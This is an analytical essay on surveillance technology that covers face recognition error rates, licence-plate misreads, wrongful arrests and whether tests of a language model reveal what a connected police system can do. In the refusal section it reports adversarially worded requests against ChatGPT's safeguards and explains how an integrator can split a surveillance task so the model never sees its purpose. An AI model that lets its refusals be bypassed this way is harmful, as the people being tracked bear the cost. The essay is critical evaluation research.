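Face recognition software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can set. The false match rate, *f*, is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold anyway. A passer-by who isn't on a watchlist of *N* faces avoids a false alert only if all *N* comparisons stay below it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. The false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that still return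 a match, is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

Suppose *f* is one in a million and the watchlist has 10,000 entries. Each person who walks past the camera then has just under a 1% chance of setting off a false alert, so 50,000 people set off about 500. If ten people on the list also walk past and the system catches nine, officers receive just over 500 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them are correct.

The same software produces far fewer false alerts with a shorter list. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who tests these algorithms at the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day. At the same *f*, the casino gets about five false alerts a day. If the police cut their list to 500 people and the same ten were still on it, they would get 25 false alerts, and more than a quarter of all alerts would be correct. Tests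 of the algorithm measure *f*, but the number of false alerts also depends on the list and where the camera goes, which the operator chooses.

The formula doesn't fit every product because it assumes that the search algorithm compares the new picture with each entry separately. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that most algorithms do this, but a significant minority don't, and some of those adjust their scores so that the false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the list grows. For these products, an evaluator has to measure the rate by running searches.

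The independence assumption is also wrong, since a passer-by who resembles one man on the list probably resembles his brother too. This doesn't make 500 an underestimate, because the average number of false matches per search is still *N* × *f*, as long as *f* is the true average for the pictures being compared. If one passer-by gets several false matches, fewer people set off alerts. A wrong value of *f* is a more serious problem.

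In Grother's results, *f* for one algorithm at a fixed threshold was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Because *f* varies this much, the makeup of the watchlist matters as well as its length. Grother gives the example of a list with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, where false matches occur only within a group, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the smaller group and 1 in 10 million for the larger. A thousand searches from each group produce about 200 false positives in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. In tests, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women gave a false positive. At that setting, one algorithm gave a false positive in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

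Poor pictures can raise *f* too. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score against a picture of someone else. A rate measured on passport photographs may therefore be much too low for a street camera. If the true *f* in the police example were one in 100,000, the 500 false alerts would become about 4,800. The operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but would then miss more of the people on the list.

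False alerts on this scale have happened in practice. Grother cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. In 2023 the agency banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years.

Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, calculated that Flock's license plate cameras, which make 20 billion scans a month, would make 200 million mistakes a month even at the company's claimed accuracy of 99%. Most of those mistakes would probably not trigger an alert, because a misread plate does so only if the wrong text matches an entry on a hot list. If one misread in 100,000 matched, police would receive 2,000 false alerts a month.

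### Strangers who look like associates

A system can also produce false leads even when every camera reads every plate correctly. Suppose an analyst wants to know who travels with the driver of the red pickup. The system has 30 sightings of the truck, each with 50 other cars nearby, and lists every car that appears in at least three of those sightings.

If the 50 cars are random draws from 100,000 vehicles, any particular car has a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing at each sighting. There are 4,060 ways to choose three sightings out of 30, so its chance of appearing at three or more is about

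4,060 × (1/2,000)³ ≈ 1 in 2 million.

Across all 100,000 vehicles, the expected number of unrelated cars on the list is 0.05. An analyst relying on this calculation would reasonably treat any car on the list as suspicious.

But the truck probably makes most of its trips on the same roads at the same times of day. If the 50 cars at each sighting come from 2,000 commuters who use that route, each commuter has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing each time. The chance of appearing three or more times rises to 3.8%, and the expected number of unrelated cars that do so rises to about 77. A higher cutoff would reduce that number, but about 13 unrelated cars would still appear at least four times, and one or two at least five times. An accomplice who accompanied the truck on only three trips would be hard to distinguish from the 77 unrelated cars.

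Real commuters are less random than this. A neighbor who leaves for work at 7:40 every morning, as the pickup does, might appear at 20 of the 30 sightings. The neighbor's car could then top any ranking based on how often two cars appear together, which is how OS Investigate ranks "associates".

A better method would compare the number of shared sightings with the number expected from each car's own habits. Three shared trips at 2 a.m. in three different towns are stronger evidence than twenty on the morning commute. An evaluator could check whether a product makes this distinction by giving it drivers whose real companions are known and counting how many strangers it ranks above those companions, since a test of plate-reading accuracy would not detect the problem.

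### Wrong and outdated records

On August 6, 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell's car with guns drawn. Quirk and Hanson (2026), in *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*, reported that a Flock camera had flagged the car in connection with a homicide in Milwaukee. The Brookfield officers called Milwaukee police and learned that the department no longer needed the car or the people in it. Milwaukee police said their staff had failed to remove the alert and Flock was not at fault.

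According to the department, the camera read the right plate, the software found a real entry on the list, and the alert reached officers close enough to act on it. Each of these parts would have passed a test. The error was in a record that one police department controlled and another relied on. Brookfield's police chief said that the officers' actions were "consistent" with the information available to them. That is probably true, but the connection between the two departments gave them the alert without the knowledge that it was out of date. One phone call corrected the error, but only after the stop. Newell said it was the second such stop that week.

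A search can also begin with too little information. In Lexington, Kentucky, a driver told police that a dark Ram 2500 pickup had been involved in a road-rage incident, and the police used Flock to look for it. *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the search led them to the wrong vehicle, and armed officers surrounded the wrong house at 4 a.m. The Ram 2500 is a common truck, so a detector that correctly labels every dark one will return many that belong to innocent people. If the right truck never passed a camera, every match will be wrong.

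Face searches have a similar weakness, because police often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. Grother points out that the false alarm rate is then 100% whenever the person in the picture isn't in the database, because the software always returns somebody. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to detect when the person is missing, if the database holds several pictures of each person. If the top candidate is the person in the search picture, that candidate's other pictures should also rank near the top, while a lookalike's other pictures are more likely to be scattered further down.

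### When a witness repeats the software's mistake

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit in 2023 shows how one wrong facial recognition match can pass through several checks. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps. Police searched with a face from surveillance video, and the software returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. They then put a photograph from her old driver's license into a six-photo lineup, although a newer license photograph existed. The victim picked Woodruff, and police arrested her. She had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit didn't mention a pregnancy. The charges against her did not stand.

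The victim's choice did not independently confirm the software's result, though it appeared to. The software had selected Woodruff because her face resembled the culprit's, and a witness trying to remember the culprit would tend to choose her for the same reason. The photograph, taken years earlier, also couldn't show that she was pregnant, which any officer who met her could see and which should have stopped the case.

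Argueta and colleagues tested whether a larger database makes this kind of mistake more likely. Their 104 participants, recruited at the University of Notre Dame, first learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. They then saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed him. In the lineups without the man, one photograph was the closest lookalike that face recognition software found in a database, and the other five were fillers, photographs of people known to be innocent.

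| Pictures in the database | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler | Correctly chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the smallest database, participants chose the lookalike only slightly more often than the average filler (8% compared with about 6%). With the largest, they chose the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler. Choosing a filler does little harm, because police already know that person is innocent, but choosing the lookalike can lead to an arrest. Participants who chose someone were also more confident with the largest database than with the 5,000-picture one.

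The experiment used only eight target faces, all of African-American men, and learning a face from photographs is easier than remembering a robber, so the exact percentages may not apply to real witnesses. The direction of the effect probably still holds, because a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, and police databases are far larger than 24,000 pictures. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million pictures. A 2026 Indiana law bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect identified by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

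### What human reviewers catch

Operators often respond to concerns about false matches by saying that a person checks each one. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how well such checks work in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They took pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, mixed in some true matches, and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. The volunteers didn't know what the algorithms had decided.

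Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest of three security settings and 21% at the highest. A stricter threshold removes the false matches that are easy to spot and leaves pairs of people who look alike. It is still worth using, because the highest setting allows about a hundredth as many false matches as the lowest, while the share that reviewers accept is only about two and a half times as high.

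Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. At these rates, review in the watchlist example would cut the false alerts from 500 to about 105 and the correct alerts from nine to six. The share of alerts that were correct would rise from under 2% to a little over 5%, so most of the people officers stopped would still be innocent.

These figures could be too pessimistic, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs at each setting, and trained examiners would probably do better. They could also be too optimistic, because all the photographs were sharp and taken from the front, and the volunteers had no time limit. An officer looking at a blurred face while the person walks away has a harder task.

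Testing the algorithm alone can't show how well human review will work. The four algorithms had similar error rates, but at the highest setting, reviewers accepted almost twice the share of false matches from some as from others. Argueta and colleagues also describe earlier research in which more accurate algorithms made examiners' work harder by producing candidate lists with more convincing lookalikes. In another experiment, longer lists led examiners to make more false identifications and fewer correct ones. In Williams's case, the list had 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth.

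### How a fluent summary hides a weak link

When a language model combines several records into a paragraph, a reviewer may not see where the uncertainty is, whereas a reviewer comparing two faces can at least see both. Suppose a system reports, "Robert Hale, who has a previous arrest, drove past the school on Tuesday evening." This is right only if the camera read the plate correctly, Hale was driving his own truck, and the arrest record belongs to him and not to another R. Hale.

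Say the first has a probability of 95% and the second 80%. The third is 69%, from the earlier record linkage example. If they are independent, the whole sentence has a probability of

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.69 ≈ 52%.

The sentence would read the same if all three links were certain. A database might show the linkage score beside the arrest record, but a summary can easily leave it out. The reviewer then has to reopen the records to find that the arrest, which the sentence presents as background, is the least certain link.

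Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, gave several AI systems 27 recordings from British police body cameras, lasting 118 minutes in total, and asked for a list of events and a transcript. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events listed by the best system overall, and that system attributed 27.7% of the remarks to the wrong speaker. A transcript that attributes an officer's threat to the person under arrest reads as smoothly as a correct one.

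The recordings were a small set of publicly released footage, mostly from news outlets, so routine footage might give different results. Mustafa and Husain attached a time interval to every event and remark so that a reviewer could go straight to the relevant footage, but this helps only if the reviewer looks at it. They propose human review but did not test it, so their experiment doesn't show how many of these errors a busy officer would catch.

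### Are these systems mostly hype?

There is some evidence that the capabilities described so far exist mainly in advertisements. None of the sixteen models on KierstonBench found a perpetrator, even with fifteen connected data sources, and regulators have accused security companies of claiming far more than their products could do.

In November 2024 the FTC acted against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-powered scanners were in more than 800 US schools. It alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles.

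Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company settled, as the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* sets out, so the allegations never went to trial. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, said the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and not the system's ability to add value to security.

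A week after the Evolv announcement, the FTC disclosed an action against IntelliVision Technologies (Akin Gump, *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, 2024). IntelliVision had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this.

These cases justify distrust of vendors' claims, including claims that critics repeat as evidence of danger. But they don't show that connected systems in general are ineffective. Evolv's scanner has to recognize objects inside bags, which is much harder than matching a plate to its registered owner. The police officers who stalked former partners needed little more than a searchable log of plate reads. A system that falls short of its vendor's claims can also have a smaller capability that still matters. A scanner that misses some knives may find most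 guns, and a system that can't identify a culprit may still cut a list of 100,000 drivers to 80.

A system that lacks a capability can still do harm. A list of 77 chance associates is poor evidence against any of them, but police can still question all 77. Rite Aid's system harmed people through its mistakes, and people who are wrongly stopped would be better off with either a system that worked or no system at all.

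An evaluator who says that a system has a capability therefore needs evidence of how often the whole chain succeeds with the operator's own watchlist, cameras and staff, not just a successful demonstration. The test has to include cases where the right answer is "nobody", because a system that always returns a name can look excellent if the culprit is always in the database. It should also count how many innocent people the system picks out for each correct result. In the watchlist example, the system can find nine out of ten wanted people, but an officer can't conclude from a match that the person in front of the camera is one of them.

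One missed knife or wrongful arrest shows that a system makes mistakes, but not that it lacks a capability, since it may succeed in most other cases. To show that a capability is absent, an evaluator must give the system the data it would have in use, try different settings and instructions, and run enough cases. If a system fails to name the right driver in 30 independent trials, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, because a system with that rate would fail all 30 trials about one time in twenty. For a police force that runs thousands of searches a month, a 10% success rate would mean hundreds of correctly identified drivers.

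## Can tests of a model reveal what the connected system can do?

Even thirty failed trials of a police system leave its abilities uncertain. A developer who tests only the language model knows less still, because those tests include none of the police's records. The argument that such tests can't reveal what a deployment can do has three premises:

1. A test supports claims only about the configuration tested, or about others on which it places a limit.
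2. What a connected system can do depends on data, permissions and staff that are absent from a test of the model.
3. Evaluators cannot reproduce these in a laboratory or place a limit on what they add.

If all three are true, model evaluations do not establish what the deployment can do. They could still be good evidence about the model and some evidence about the deployment.

A test of one configuration can set an upper limit on how well an untested one will perform. Suppose a town's analysts can use five plate readers to name the driver in 60% of cases. If the town disconnects two of the readers, the analysts will presumably succeed in no more than 60% of cases.

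### The configuration tested and the one in use

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, defend something close to the first two premises. They write a deployed system's behavior as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), S is the software around it, including prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including its users and whoever oversees them. In their example, two clinical systems use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. Asked about a drug interaction, the first answers immediately and the second asks for the missing facts. A test of the weights gives the same result for both systems, so it can't predict this difference.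 Nor could it distinguish a town that has a county's plate reads from one that licenses the same model and has none.

The paper is about alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend), not capability. Its main evidence is an audit of 16 benchmarks, which two outside coders scored from 0 to 2 on eight properties. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. Only one even partly measured whether the user can control how the model reaches its answer. A benchmark of this kind could mark the sentence about Robert Hale's arrest right or wrong, but would not show whether an analyst could tell that the arrest was the weakest link.

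Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with 180 transcripts, covering three models and four sets of instructions. The instructions ranged from those for a plain chatbot to those telling the model to help users verify its answers. Coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. The verification instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check its answers from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every set of instructions.

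The experiment is weak evidence about surveillance because it had only 60 transcripts per model and no task that involved finding anyone. But it does show that the effect of the surrounding software can depend on the model. An evaluator who added the instructions' effect on Claude to GPT-4o's score would have wrongly predicted a large improvement.

The first premise is still a little too strict. A crash test destroys the car, but the result applies to other cars because the manufacturer builds them to the same design. Likewise, tests of one configuration can support claims about similar ones if somebody can check that they are similar.

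Outsiders mostly can't check even whether the commercial language model in use is the same one that was tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. It looked for a version label on the model the developer evaluated, a label on the model users reach, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests. None of the 13 providers' documentation contained all three. The audit also tested some deployed models directly and found that behavior could vary with the language of the request, the service running the model and the date.

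In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found much the same gap in a similar sample of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers gave their models dated or versioned names, and seven published numerical safety results. But none let an outsider trace an answer back to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it. DeepSeek, for instance, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Six developers also restricted benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, in ways that might discourage outside tests.

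Even a fixed model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a safety result obtained through one provider did not hold for the same model name at another.

Both audits used only public information, and a missing label doesn't prove that a model changed. A police force could require a fixed version in its contract, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It would then know which model it had, but it would still need to find out what the model could do with the force's records.

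### Tests that already include tools and records

Many model evaluations now give the model tools, so the second premise is less clearly true than it would be if they all only asked the model questions. KierstonBench, for example, includes data and permissions, although both are invented.

Some tests use real data. Lermen and colleagues, and later Wen and Li, had agents identify people on the open web by searching the same pages that anyone else could. Such a test comes close to actual deployment by a private person trying to learn who is behind a forum account.

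Whether a test includes the decisive data depends on who holds it. Evaluators can search the web, but they usually can't search a county's license plate reads and arrest files. If they invent substitute records, these may lack the errors in the real ones. Police stopped Amber Newell because another department had left an old alert in place, and a simulated city will contain errors like that only if its designers think to add them.

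Evaluators rarely test a system together with the staff who would use it, which can make it look weaker than it is. KierstonBench penalizes a system for ranking the culprit third in a list of five suspects, but a detective who could check five alibis in an afternoon might well solve the case with that list.

Model evaluations can include tools, records and rules, but they usually lack the particular records, permissions and staff that determine what a given police force can do.

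### Could a laboratory set an upper limit?

Evaluators may not need the real records if they can invent better ones. They could build a city with a camera on every corner, complete and error-free files, and no limits on searching. They could then give the model expert analysts, the best available tools and as many attempts as it wanted. If every real deployment has worse data, tighter permissions and less skilled staff, then

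V(real deployment) ≤ V(laboratory),

where V is again the share of cases in which the staff succeed. If the laboratory team names the right driver only 2% of the time, no police force using that model should do better. This is the most serious challenge to the third premise, because it requires no access to anyone's private files. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, recommend synthetic scenarios for a similar reason: they would let evaluators stress-test government systems without revealing classified data.

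The limit is valid only if the invented records are at least as revealing as the real ones. Real people have identifying habits, such as buying coffee at 7:10 every weekday and parking by the same swimming pool every Thursday. If a simulator scattered trips at random, its invented people would be harder to identify than real ones, and the laboratory limit would be too low.

Evaluators also have to try at least as hard as any later integrator to draw out a model's capabilities, and developers themselves doubt that they do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses severe risks, treats a single round of elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the company does in its risk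 assessments.

Existing results don't yet provide a useful upper limit on what connected systems can do. Each model tested on KierstonBench failed all five tasks that asked for a perpetrator, but a model with a true success rate of 45% would fail five independent tasks about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 failures in a row. Each failure would also have to follow a serious effort, not a single twenty-minute attempt. Such testing should be feasible in a simulated city, where inventing another crime takes little work.

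For easy tasks, a laboratory limit would be correct but useless. With perfect records, almost any current model could find the registered owner of a plate, so the limit might be 99%. The same limit would apply to a town where the lookup works 95% of the time and to a town without cameras, where it never works. Laboratory limits could be most informative for hard tasks, such as naming a culprit from scattered clues, but would reveal little about the simple plate searches that officers used to stalk former partners.

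Some researchers are trying to make tests more like actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, uses simulated deployments to find how a new model misbehaves and estimate how often it will do so after release. *Operational Alignment* proposes an audit that keeps a decision's relevant facts fixed and changes one realistic condition at a time, to find which condition makes a model break a rule.

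An evaluator could adapt the second method to measure capabilities by giving the same analysts fifty cases with seven days of plate reads and fifty comparable cases with thirty days. The difference in their results would show how much the longer retention period added. But a developer can simulate only the connections it knows about, and an integrator may add others after the model's release.

### Private data, changing connections and many combinations

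A police force already has its own files and could run the test itself, so the privacy of real police data is not a good defense of the third premise. That privacy is a good reason to doubt what model developers can test. Outsiders might never see the police force's results. Pozniak and Sania observe that the most consequential deployments in foreign policy are the least visible, because governments and their suppliers both have reasons to keep quiet. Police systems can have the same problem, but a lack of disclosure doesn't show that testing is impossible.

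A connected system can also change after it is tested. An agency can switch on the immigration hot list with a checkbox, a vendor can add a database, and a developer can update the model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* offers a proof that tests which examine only a model's responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. That result concerns behavior, not capability, but a capability test also describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. Evaluators could test again after each important change, but someone would have to tell them about it. The two audits of model providers suggest that outsiders often won't be told.

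The number of possible combinations is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Fifteen data sources that can each be on or off make 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. At twenty minutes a task, running all 32 KierstonBench tasks on each combination would take a single model almost 40 years.

Evaluators can skip testing nearly all combinations of the fifteen sources if adding a source never lowers the success rate, a reasonable assumption when staff can ignore sources they don't need. The success rate with all fifteen connected is then an upper limit for every smaller combination. Another fifteen tests, each with one source disconnected, would show which sources matter most, but they would miss sources that duplicate each other. If two plate-reader networks overlap, for example, removing one may change little, while removing both makes the search fail. Testing the removal of every pair would take 105 more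 runs.

The shortcut doesn't work for errors, because a longer watchlist produces more false alerts, and another source of names can produce more wrong suspects even as it helps find the right one. The number of combinations is therefore a better reason to doubt laboratory estimates of a system's errors than to doubt the limits on its capabilities found in the laboratory.

The third premise is too pessimistic about what evaluators could do. A laboratory could add realistic records, permissions and analysts to its tests, although it would then be testing more than the model. The argument works against model evaluations as developers usually run them, but it doesn't rule out a good test of the connected system.

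### Does a weak model rule a capability out?

A model's failure at a task, even with strong elicitation, rules out that capability in a system containing the model only if the system has no other way to do the task.

Plate readers and searchable police databases are decades older than today's language models. The platform in Xinjiang was flagging people more than five years before ChatGPT, and the officers who stalked former partners needed only a search box. A modern police system would keep all these abilities if its language model were replaced with one that couldn't write a database query. In the earlier formula, if staff succeed 70% of the time with the data alone, adding a useless model they can ignore leaves that rate unchanged.

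A weak camera model can also be enough if a truck passes many plate readers and they don't all fail for the same reason.

A weak model rules out a capability when nothing else can do the model's work in time. Suppose analysts have one hour to find every truck with a ladder rack in a month of footage, and the encoder can't tell a ladder rack from a roof box. The analysts can't watch that much footage in an hour, so they can't complete the search. They may be able to after the vendor installs a better encoder. An evaluator who reports a capability as absent should therefore name the model version and the time limit, and check whether the staff could succeed without the model.

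### What refusal tests measure

Some tests examine whether a model will help with surveillance, not whether it can carry it out. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) submitted 110 surveillance-related requests to ChatGPT's public website without logging in. Half were in plain language. The other half were worded to get around the model's safeguards, and they received substantive answers somewhat more often.

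ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of the 55 plain requests. It answered six of seven about planning physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but only two of seven about automated surveillance workflows. It answered all four plain requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as cameras with biometric databases, and 11 of 12 such requests when the adversarial ones are included. Hussain and Vincent conclude that the model failed to recognize the added risk of combining capabilities that look harmless on their own.

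That may be right, but four requests are too few to show it. A model that answered only half of such requests would still answer all four about 6% of the time. At least one of the four was openly about suppressing a protest movement, so it did not look innocuous. The model may have treated that request as a question about how authoritarian governments behave.

The overall 60% rate is also hard to generalize. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show a range of possible answers rather than to represent what users ask. One person judged all the answers, although two AI models used as additional judges agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. OpenAI's website didn't show which version of the model had answered, so other researchers couldn't be sure they were repeating the test on the same version.

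ChatGPT had no camera feeds or police files in this study. It was willing to advise on where to put cameras, but that doesn't show that the advice would work or that the model could follow anyone through a city.

A model that refused all 110 requests could still be useful in a surveillance system. Suppose it always refuses to "find out who drives this red pickup and who their friends are." An integrator could write software that never sends it that request. The software could instead use the model to convert "Tuesday evening near the school" into a time range and a list of cameras, and later to extract a name and address from a registration record. Ordinary database code could do the rest, including counting how often each car appears near the pickup.

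A city parking office might send the model the same requests while looking for the owner of a towed car. The software leaves the purpose of the search out of every request, so the model can't refuse the police analyst without also refusing the parking office, which would make it useless to that office. A refusal rate measured on requests that openly state their purpose therefore doesn't apply to this deployment, where the model never receives one.

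Refusals matter more when one model plans the whole investigation and its input makes the purpose clear. Both were true when GPT-6 Astra declined to identify protesters in the simulated city. Refusals also matter when the user has only a public chatbot and no engineer to divide up the task, so a refusal may stop someone like a jealous ex-boyfriend.

Developers can also look for patterns across many requests. Hussain and Vincent recount that in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for human rights protests. Debugging is a routine request, and OpenAI's evidence came from how people were using the model, not from a test before its release. OpenAI couldn't have collected that evidence if the model had been running on someone else's servers.

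### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that state which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR did not list surveillance as a threat for any of the twelve. The nearest entries were probably unlawful discrimination, in NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks, and large-scale manipulation, in Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's.

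Several companies have updated their frameworks since then, and the newer versions have a similar focus.

| Framework | Risks it sets thresholds or tiers for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

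Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It leaves concerns that aren't catastrophic to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The further risks that OpenAI said it was studying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* included models that replicate themselves and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but not surveillance.

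The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that developers' frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance. Developers can still forbid surveillance in their terms of use, train models to refuse certain requests and ban accounts. These measures govern how people use a model, but they don't measure what someone could do by connecting it to a city's cameras.

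One reason for the omission may be how companies define severe harm. OpenAI's definition includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Surveillance usually harms people one at a time, and much of the harm is neither death nor damage to property. A police system could reveal where thousands of people worship or receive medical treatment without causing such an incident.

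The frameworks account for some of the limits of testing a model alone. Google says it tries to test models with suitable software and computing power, to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. This is sensible, but the company chooses those systems to match the risks in its framework. A simulated police database would belong in these tests only if surveillance were one of those risks.

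OpenAI says that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed at the level of the system, for example by monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. The same reasoning applies to surveillance, where the outcome depends even more on what a customer connects to the model. But a developer monitoring its own service sees the requests that reach its model, while the integrator and the police hold the camera network, the search logs and the list of people stopped.

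## How a connected system can be tested

A police force already has the cameras, records, permissions and staff needed to test its system. Face recognition testers have worked with police on such tests for years, and have found that a system can perform much worse on the street than on recorded video.

### Three kinds of biometric test

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs software on stored pictures or video. A scenario evaluation puts recruited people in front of a complete system, cameras included, in a setting that imitates its intended use. An operational evaluation tests the system where it is in use, on the people who pass by. This comes closest to what the public experiences, but testers usually can't count the people the system missed, because they don't know who walked past.

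Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) got around this problem by placing volunteers it could identify in the crowd. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that 405 volunteers walked past police cameras at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. Most came from acting agencies, and the rest were police cadets. They scanned a barcode after each pass, so NPL knew who had been there and when. The police kept them off the live watchlist to avoid interrupting the operation. NPL later ran the saved video through the NEC software that the police used, with its own watchlists.

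One replay used a watchlist that included the volunteers, to measure how often the software found them. Another used a watchlist of about 178,000 police custody photographs, all of other people, so any match to a volunteer had to be wrong. At the default threshold, the software found the volunteers on 89% of their passes in the first replay and produced a false alert on 0.3% of passes in the second. NPL scaled the false alert rate down to about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000.

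The same software ranked the right person first in every one of about 4,000 searches with still photographs of the volunteers. It did worse on the street, especially when the street was crowded. On the busiest day, it found volunteers taller than 170 centimeters on 91% of passes and shorter ones on 77%, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers.

In Cardiff, the cameras failed in extreme heat, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. The software then missed many more volunteers. NPL corrected for this later by rerunning the video with settings that accepted smaller faces and faces turned further from the camera. The 89% figure includes this correction, but it came too late to help the police find anyone who walked past that afternoon.

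In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* reported results on the same video for another company's software, which Essex Police uses with a threshold of 55.

| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts, 180,000 on the list | Expected with 18,000 | Expected with 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
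| 50 | 92% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |

Whether the software treats groups fairly also depends on how the police use it. At threshold 50, the false alert rate with the full list was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White women. With 18,000 people on the list, NPL expects a rate of 0.27% for Black women. It judged that setup inequitable because the rate is above the 0.1% limit that British police guidance suggests. With 1,800 people, the expected rate is 0.027%, and NPL judged the same software equitable at the same threshold.

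NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups in false alerts at threshold 55. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the volunteers set off only seven false alerts, all involving three people, none of whom was White. At threshold 40, which produced enough false alerts to compare groups, the rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women.

NPL calls this work a technology evaluation, although the footage came from real deployments. NPL could repeat the test by reusing the footage, without anyone having to walk past a camera again. But the volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day they walked past the camera, all five days were bright and sunny, and no officer judged the matches.

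### What happened on the street in Essex

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex's system in the field. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford while the system was in use. At threshold 55, the system found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. If 100 wanted people walked past, the system would be expected to find 89 of them based on the NPL result, and 51 based on the Cambridge result.

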